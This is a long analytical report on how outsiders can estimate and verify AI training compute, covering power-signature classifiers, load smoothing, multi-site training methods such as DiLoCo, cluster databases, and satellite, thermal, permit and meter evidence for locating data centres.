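Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites this result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different task. The classifiers also used data from individual servers, including how busy their chips were, which a meter outside the building doesn't record. Heim and colleagues mention other classifiers that used only power data, but these sorted other kinds of scientific computing.

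Heim and colleagues give three reasons the results may not carry over to frontier training. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than in commercial use. They tried only a few hardware configurations and sizes. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and the classifier gets 95% of each group right. It would correctly flag nine or ten runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

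Later studies looked at training directly. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used once-a-second readings from the chips' own sensors, including power and memory use, to identify training with an average accuracy of 98.2%. The data covered 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 other jobs. Because 61% of the jobs were training, the average is a poor guide to how often false alarms would occur at a site where training is rare. The operator's software reports the readings, so an inspector would have to trust the operator or secure the sensors.

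Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own sensors. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

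The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step, which depends mainly on memory speed and so draws less power than the calculations before it. Every training recording contained at least one full update, but a random five-second sample of a slower run might not. The study also used only one chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters. An inspector would need access inside the building to attach the probe.

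Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter for a whole site could reveal a dominant training run. Operators keep power recordings from large training sites private, so the researchers simulated them. In these simulations, one job, either training or inference, used 90% of the AI power, and smaller training jobs used the rest. The detection program searched five minutes of readings for a steady or slowly drifting rhythm. It detected at least 96% of the dominant training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings without one. In further simulations, it still detected runs that used only a fifth of the AI power.

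The method needs a fast power meter. It worked with at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, but found only a third of the runs with one reading a second. Electricity bills are far too coarse, and Meta's routine rack measurements would also be too slow, because its power supplies average their readings over a second and the company logs them only every few seconds.

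If each five-minute period were tested separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean almost three false alarms a day at each site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

These rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part follows a published model, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements. The detector also responds to any regular rhythm in power draw, which can come from large batches of inference that a company runs in step or from a chip's own power-control system. In April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection, and there is still none for real sites.

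Operators can make all these methods less reliable by disguising their training, though most of the disguises researchers have tested make training slower or less efficient.

A correct detection shows that some synchronised job is under way, and perhaps how long it has been running, but not how many operations it has performed. To estimate that, an inspector would have to go back to the total energy, which Kimpson and colleagues found to be a weak limit on the amount of computation.

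### Smoothing the load for the grid

The power swings that might reveal training are a problem for the electricity grid, which must balance supply and demand at every moment. Generators can't follow a load that changes by tens of megawatts every second, and the swings can destabilise the grid and damage equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that limit how strongly a site's load may oscillate. Operators therefore have good reasons to flatten their power draw even if they aren't trying to hide training.

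Meta uses software to smooth out swings in a training job's power draw. At the 150 MW site, Ardestani and colleagues had each chip run meaningless calculations whenever the training job left it idle. These calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and they are scaled back when the training job needs the circuits. The method slowed training by less than 3%, and on a cluster the size of the whole site it removed the training pulses from the power trace completely. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar Nvidia feature, a "power burner" mode that keeps chips drawing power so that the load falls gradually when a job ends.

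Storage can do the same without wasting operations. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that stores energy in the rack and releases it when demand jumps. It can supply up to 10 kilowatts, its parts cost $3,500, and it works with any training software. At the same price per kilowatt, parts for 100 MW would cost $35 million, about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for that much IT capacity and its buildings. *EasyRider*'s design spreads millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more, which should remove most of a fluctuation that repeats every second.

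In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, smoothing out half of the power swing around the training rhythm barely affected detection. Removing 90% to 100% of it cut detection to between 45% and 63% at the frequencies where the filter worked best. They didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, which would leave no variation for the site's meter to detect. A smooth power trace is therefore poor evidence that a site isn't training a model, especially if its grid connection requires a smooth load.

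Filler calculations also inflate estimates based on energy. The chips do perform these operations, which raises the site's average power draw, but the operations don't contribute to the model. An analyst who converted Meta's electricity use into training compute would wrongly include them.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that if energy storage smooths the power draw, an inspector could put the meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still visible. That wouldn't work at Meta's site, because the chips themselves produce the filler load. The inspector would need to know what the chips were calculating, which metering power was meant to avoid.

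## Counting clusters and training across several sites

The estimates so far assume that each training run happens at one site. A developer can also divide a run among several sites, in which case no single site's power limits the size of the run. Counting clusters instead of measuring power doesn't avoid this problem, because the count depends on where one cluster ends and the next begins.

A set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job could fill one hall, one building, a campus, or several campuses joined by fibre-optic cable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, limits a cluster to one "contiguous campus", while a 2023 US executive order limited it to a single data centre.

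The number of clusters at Microsoft's Fairwater sites depends on how a cluster is defined. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each site as "a single, coherent cluster", with up to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips on one network. But the company has connected the Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the aim as a network of sites "supporting that one job". The campus definition counts the two sites separately, though a developer who trains one model on both is using them as a single cluster.

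### Why the network sets the boundary

In synchronous training, every group of chips must share its gradient (its proposed changes to the model's parameters) before any group can start the next step. One slow connection therefore leaves all the other chips idle.

The two properties of a connection that matter are bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and latency, the time a signal takes to arrive. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it needs about 5 microseconds to cross a one-kilometre campus and at least 5.6 milliseconds to get from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

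Whether a few milliseconds matter depends on how the developer divides the work. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among chips, which must exchange data many times within each training step, so it works best inside a rack. At Fairwater, chips in the same rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second, 18 times the rate between racks. Data parallelism is the easiest way to spread a run over long distances, because each site has a complete copy of the model and processes different data, and the sites need to combine their gradients only once per step.

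### What cluster counts have shown

Pilz and colleagues compiled the largest public list of AI clusters from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and automated web searches. A system qualified if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time. They analysed 470 of the 825 entries, including 389 systems that had started operating since 2019. They left out 36 entries that were not, or might not be, single clusters.

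Between 2019 and early 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs doubled each year. About half the growth in speed came from more chips and half from faster ones. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems, and Pilz and colleagues calculated the rest from the chips, so the power figures are not independent evidence.

They also compared the largest company-owned clusters with the largest known training runs. The clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation. Even a complete list of clusters would therefore have been a poor guide to the size of the largest run.

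The list covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varies by company and chip. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes 20% to 37% of the Nvidia H100s made before 2025, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

An analyst can correct a total for missing systems, but the correction is larger than most of the errors in the power conversion. The American systems on the list had 850,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. The list's estimated coverage implies multiplying this by five to ten, which gives 4.3 to 8.5 million. The correction varies even more between companies. If the list showed 100,000 H100-equivalents each for Meta and Amazon, the coverage rates would imply about 230,000 for Meta and a million for Amazon.

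Finding one more cluster can also change a country's total considerably. The first Colossus site, with 200,000 chips, made up almost a quarter of the American total. Growth rates for the leading systems can be estimated from an incomplete list, but only if it includes the largest systems. Pilz and colleagues found a matching cluster for only about half of the 25 largest training runs. They could estimate their list's coverage only by comparing it with chip production and sales.

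Epoch AI's newer database covers a larger share of global capacity, but each entry is a site. Neither database shows which of its entries a developer has combined for one training run.

### Synchronous training between campuses

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that their number and distance apart are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided the data among several nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly all on one campus. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

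Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether the method could support a much larger run. Its hypothetical 10 GW run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and training it would take 100 days and 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

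The question is whether the sites can exchange gradients quickly enough. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The developer trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, with 1.1 billion in each step. That makes about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds.
2. Epoch AI allows the exchange to take 5% of that time, or roughly 250 milliseconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres.
4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient contains about 1.15 million gigabits. A connection of 6 million gigabits per second would transmit it in about 190 milliseconds.

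The total is a little under 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit. Distance accounts for only about a ninth of that time, so bandwidth is the harder requirement. Each connection would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

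The 5% delay is a worst case, because the sites could send part of each gradient while still calculating the rest. But the estimate assumes that coordinating the chips within each site is a solved problem, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a run of this size. Microsoft says its two Fairwater sites can train a model together, but it doesn't name one they have trained.

### Exchanging updates less often

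A developer without such fast connections can let the sites work separately for longer. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, H. The sites then average their changes:

average change = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − site's parameters now)

Subtracting this average difference from the old parameters would give the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the new one and produces a better model. All the sites then continue from the same updated parameters. Because they communicate only once every H steps, they send 1/H as much data as in ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used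 up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, so the connection doesn't have to carry the whole model at once. When it shortens updates to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Sites using either version still have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data, and sends the combined result back while the sites carry on training. If one site fails, the others keep training.

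Douillard (2026) reports that Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. He considers that speed achievable with existing internet links between data centres. In simulations with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In separate training experiments, models trained with the two methods averaged 64.1% and 64.4% on benchmarks, respectively.

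The method also makes it harder to tell which sites belong to a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPUs without lowering the model's performance. In another experiment, they started with four groups of chips and at times added up to 12 more, as a company might when it had idle computers elsewhere. This cut training time by 38% for the same number of operations. An observer who identified only the sites in use at the start of such a run would miss most of the chips used later.

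How much efficiency these methods lose is uncertain. Epoch AI cites research on DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites reduces effective compute by another factor of 1.5, a run at 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a single-site run. The near-identical benchmark scores for Decoupled DiLoCo suggest a smaller loss, but an average score may not reveal a modest difference in effective compute.

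Those tests were also small. One of the larger ones trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The largest runs over the public internet by the end of 2025 had used somewhat more, between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, or at most about a sixteenth of the European threshold. One of them, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging updates.

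The scale of training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI still doubts that internet training will catch up this decade, mainly because developers would struggle to gather enough chips. Compute thresholds below the frontier are easier to reach. At its peak, the volunteer computing project Folding@home had enough capacity to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold, without a large data centre that could be detected.

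Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because the sites that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model instead of waiting for every update. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 training run, used over 800 machines or groups of machines, and those generating answers supplied four times as much compute as those updating the model. Most of the work would have looked like ordinary inference to an outside observer.

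### One 500 MW run at ten sites

Suppose a developer needs 500 MW of IT power for a 90-day training run and divides it equally among ten sites. All ten use GB200 servers and reach 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. With the conversion factors used earlier, each 50 MW site has about 60,500 H100-equivalents and performs 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁷ across the ten sites.

An observer who looks at each site separately would conclude that no run could exceed 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4, but the real run is about seven times the size of Grok 4's. A cluster database would list ten medium-sized systems, each with about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

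Adding up the company's sites would give the right answer here only because the company is using them all to train one model. If it were using them for ten separate runs, the sum would overstate the compute used for each run.

| Estimate of the largest run | Result (FLOP) | If all sites share one run | If each site has its own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each site separately | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 10 times too low | Correct |
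| From the company's total | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | Correct | 10 times too high |

Dividing a training run across several sites hides the most when the threshold is high. One of the 50 MW sites could reach 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half days, so it would attract attention under the European rule even by itself. It would need about 240 days to reach 10²⁷, while all ten sites together would need 24.

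An observer also has to total sites by the company that uses the chips, which may not be the company that owns them. OpenAI uses both Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Adding up sites by owner would put these in separate totals. If five landlords each owned two of the sites in the example, the largest total would be only 100 MW. The observer would need to know who rents the chips, which power readings don't show.

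Connections between sites are weak evidence that the sites share a training run. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for its AI network. Some of it is new and some is repurposed older cable, so a new link may not require visible construction. Microsoft also uses the network to move many kinds of work between sites.

If the ten sites trained synchronously, their power draw should rise and fall at the same rate. An inspector with a fast meter at each site could look for this pattern, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated only single sites, so this check remains untested. Sites using Decoupled DiLoCo would have no common rhythm, because each site takes its training steps independently.

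Dividing the run might be only a small burden for the developer. With fast connections, Epoch AI's worst-case delay of 5% would add four or five days. With DiLoCo, the number of operations grows by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, so ten sites would need about 1.6 times as many. The run would then last about 140 days instead of 90, or need about 780 MW to finish in 90 days. A company total based on power would include these extra operations, as a threshold in FLOP would, but it would overstate the model's capability.

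### Why companies still build large campuses

The main reply to these concerns is that companies are still putting as many chips as they can in one place. Epoch AI guessed in November 2025 that training at single sites would remain the norm for two years, because planned campuses were growing quickly enough to hold the largest runs. One planned site in Wyoming would start at 1.8 GW and could expand to 10 GW. A single campus is also simpler to run, has fewer connections that can fail, and needs permits from fewer authorities. It lets the developer adopt a future training method that requires more communication.

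Microsoft is less confident that one site will be enough. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Power is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. It expects companies to divide runs that need more than 10 GW among sites with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

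Commercial developers are therefore likely to keep building sites that outsiders can find, even if they train across several of them. Outsiders could then still use power draw to locate frontier computing, but they couldn't use the size of one site to put an upper limit on the compute in a training run. Russinovich's comments suggest that such a limit is already doubtful for the largest developers.

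Epoch AI sees little benefit in dividing a training run among more than a thousand small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them". Developers came to prefer large campuses when no law penalised large sites, and a rule that applied only above 100 MW per site would give some of them a reason to build at 50 MW to avoid it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists both hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among the things inspectors would have to rule out. Pilz and colleagues expect distributed training to shift attention from single supercomputers to each company's total computing capacity.

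## What outsiders can see of a data centre

To estimate a company's total data-centre power, an observer has to find its sites and estimate the power of each. The United States has no public list of planned data centres like the ones for power plants, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, and developers often work through obscurely named holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Outsiders therefore have to combine satellite images, permits, electricity records, thermal images and company announcements. Only the electricity records measure power directly, and they are seldom public.

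### Buildings, fans and substations

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment stands beside the building or on its roof. From above, it looks like rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators look like rows of long boxes without fans, usually along the sides of the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, it is usually an open grey slab with transformers and cables on it.

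These features vary by country. In China, substations are often inside buildings, with only their cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors.

How much an analyst can see in a satellite image depends mainly on its resolution. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, enough to show when a developer clears land or puts on a roof. An analyst needs a resolution of about 50 centimetres to recognise the equipment, and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a chiller. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can hide the site.

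Images are better for examining a known place than for searching a whole country. Epoch AI learned from press reports that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings, which it recognised because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without such a lead, because the buildings can look ordinary.

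### From fans to megawatts

A data centre's cooling equipment has to remove about as much heat as its computers produce, so the equipment's capacity indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. A formula then converts cooling capacity into IT power:

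IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Suppose a building has 40 chillers that can each remove 3 MW of heat, or 120 MW in total. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, its IT power is 100 MW. An analyst who missed four of the chillers in a blurred image would estimate 90 MW.

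Google's Omaha site provided a good test of estimating cooling capacity from fans. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model predicted that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry standard is three gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, and each ton is 4,396 watts, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the prediction.

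The match is less informative about IT power. Epoch AI estimates that each Omaha building has only 79 MW of IT power, little more than a third of that cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers or sized the towers for very hot days. An analyst who knew the exact cooling capacity and divided it by an overhead of 1.2 would have estimated 175 MW, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Epoch AI also adjusted the model using the comparisons with other estimates described earlier, so the model's fairly close agreement with those estimates is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be.

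Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times out of five. If it estimates 100 MW, for example, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW at that rate. About 20 of the 99 sites in its database in November 2026 would then have estimates that are further off. Even for a site as famous as the first Colossus, Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The estimates are uncertain partly because an image doesn't show how fast the fans turn.

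Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. A tower can remove far more heat because it evaporates water, so the cooling model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI realised was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the site at 369 MW of IT power in July 2026, about a quarter of the mistaken figure, and didn't list the cooling model among its methods. A smaller error, such as an estimate of 200 MW for a 100 MW site, would have been much harder to notice.

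The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, such as those at New Carlisle, because they have no obvious fans outside. Such a data centre can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. With the conversion factors used earlier, 30,000 Trainium2 chips would need about 26 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more computing into each building.

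### Signs that a building is running

A finished building may stand idle for months before its computers start running. At Omaha, Epoch AI mostly inferred the start dates from the progress of construction. It assumed the first building was running by April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around the building had looked complete for five.

At Huawei's site in Horinger, Epoch AI found more direct signs of operation. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI saw these smears on several buildings, and in some cases also saw parked cars or water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI judged that the building wasn't yet operating at full capacity, and counted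 it as operational in May, when the smears appeared.

Thermal cameras can show the heat a data centre gives off. Microsoft announced on 23 June 2026 that its first Fairwater facility in Wisconsin was fully operational. Weeks later, the industry database IIR Energy still listed both of the facility's halls as under construction. SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 20 August to check whether one of the halls was running.

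Satellites may be able to do similar work without low-altitude flights. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this would probably be enough to see heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but treats the method as a subject for future research. For now, thermal images are better evidence that a building is running than of how many megawatts it uses.

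### Permits and company statements

Permits contain details that images can't show. Besides the air-quality permit for its generators, a data centre often needs water and building permits. Epoch AI has found applications with blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Many, but not all, American local governments put these documents online, and the rules vary even more between countries.

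A permit describes a plan, which the developer may change. Fairwater Wisconsin shows how uncertain such plans can be. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the site would need 3.3 GW by late 2027, but called this more speculative than its other estimates. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That would mean 2.7 to 3.2 GW for the whole facility, slightly less than first projected and several months later.

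Companies sometimes disclose details that no permit contains, such as the number of chips at Abilene, but they also have reasons to exaggerate how fast they are progressing. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It said work had begun and the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images, which confirmed that work had begun by October 2024. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not appear close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but in the same April update it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Someone who relied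 on the first announcement would have counted 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early.

### Electricity meters and on-site generators

A utility knows how much electricity a site takes from the grid without having to infer it from the cooling fans. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* points out that utilities and grid operators see only the total, and usually can't tell how much goes to computing and how much to cooling. A rise in power draw on a hot afternoon may come from the chillers rather than the computers.

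A site's average meter reading is also lower than its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity.

A utility's figure for a data centre leaves out behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated on site. In May 2025, the Memphis utility said it was supplying the first Colossus site with 150 MW and that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. The site also had gas turbines, whose output wasn't included in the utility's figure. A site that generated all its own electricity would be missing from the utility's consumption records.

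Satellite images can show turbines, which are larger than backup generators and have cylindrical exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. At Colossus, outsiders could check the number of turbines against the air-quality permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI's permits allowed 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation says civil society groups commissioned the photography flight.

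After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from that October showed 12. The number of turbines gives a rough idea of a site's power supply, but some may be spares, and an image doesn't show how much power each one is producing.

Colossus also shows how outsiders can combine images with a utility's disclosures. The utility had published a labelled satellite image that gave the planned capacity of one new substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists saw a substation of about the same size next to it and inferred from this disclosure that the second could also supply 150 MW. The utility's later statements supported the inference.

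The turbines that power a data centre can be on another site, even in another state. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission faster, according to researchers quoted by TechSpot. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's permits could have missed them.

Epoch AI expects almost all large sites to connect to the grid eventually, even if they start with their own generators to open sooner. The gap in the grid's records may therefore be temporary, but it can cover the first months in which a new site can train models.

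### How much of the world's AI computing observers have found

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch compares the capacity of the sites it has found with an estimate of world capacity based on chip sales, and both figures are uncertain. If the missing sites use chips similar to those in the 15.7 GW of sites it had found by November, the world total would be between 20 and 52 GW.

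*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, gives a much lower figure. It reports that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched the database with 13 American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. The study applied this older percentage to a newer and larger total, of which the original 2.5 million would be only 12%.

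The increase from 15% to 46% came largely from adding more sites, so neither number shows how much computing is impossible to find. Epoch AI prioritises the largest data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Commercial researchers cover more sites. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks over 5,000 data centres of all kinds, using property records, electricity use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, but it is available only to paying clients.

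Coverage also varies by country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were in China. It attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns readers not to treat the count as a measure of where companies are building.

Outsiders can find a site without learning whose it is. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in one version of its database, and marks how confident it is in each name. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner of a site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new name as speculative. A change like this can move a data centre from one company's total to another's without changing the site's estimated power.

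### The smallest site that stands out

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, and that detection is much harder below that. They equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, a round figure. With the conversion factors used earlier, 10 MW of IT power would supply about 6,900 H100s, or newer chips with the computing capacity of about 12,000 H100s.

A 2025 program by Joshua Clymer identifies data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

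Cooling equipment may explain this result. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten expect the equipment to change with a site's size, and how common similar equipment is on American commercial buildings.

| Site size | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Similar equipment on other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
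| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which have 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged units on 43% of buildings, which have 58% of all floor space |

A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small seldom has cooling towers. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

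These percentages support the argument less clearly than they seem to. Cooling towers are on 3% of smaller buildings, and central chillers are on 3% of all buildings, so by that measure the equipment at 10 MW is no rarer than at 1 MW. The case for a sharp drop depends more on the size of the towers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tall arrays on the ground, which look different from the small rooftop units on some commercial buildings.

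Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, as do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A data centre near 0.1 MW also resembles many ordinary businesses that use power around the clock.

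Checking both a building's appearance and its power draw helps distinguish data centres from paper mills, which can have a similarly steady load, and from warehouses, which can look similar but don't draw 10 MW. But searching electricity records requires the utilities' cooperation.

The 10 MW figure rests on very little data. Clymer's program missed nothing larger than 3.2 MW, so it could start to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a program that could find half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites.

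The real limit could also be higher, because Amazon's standard buildings can exceed 10 MW without any obvious fans outside. The program's success rate doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are easier to see in public images. An analyst with a clear image of the right building may recognise a 10 MW data centre, but a nationwide search might still miss it.

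A site near the detection limit, with 10 MW of IT power, could perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about 12 days using GB200 servers at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the fifth Omaha building in 2028, it would take about three days. If the detection limit stays at 10 MW, the amount of computing that can fit below it will grow as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

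### Who can see what

The same data centre can look very different to its neighbours, its electricity supplier and a foreign government.

| Observer | What it can usually obtain | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Commercial satellite images, published permits, company statements | Meter readings, unpublished permits |
| Utility | Grid consumption, contracted capacity, the customer's address | Output of on-site generators, split between computing and cooling |
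| Domestic regulator | Permits and inspections within its own field, and other records if the law allows | A complete picture, unless agencies share what they know |
| Foreign state | Its own and commercial satellite images, published records, intelligence reports | Meter readings, unpublished permits, permission to fly over the site |

A domestic government could in principle get the best view of a data centre, because it can demand records and send inspectors. But an air-quality office may hold the list of generators while the utility holds the meter readings, and neither has much reason to estimate the site's computing capacity. An AI regulator's ability to obtain both sets of records depends on its legal powers and on local rules for energy reporting.

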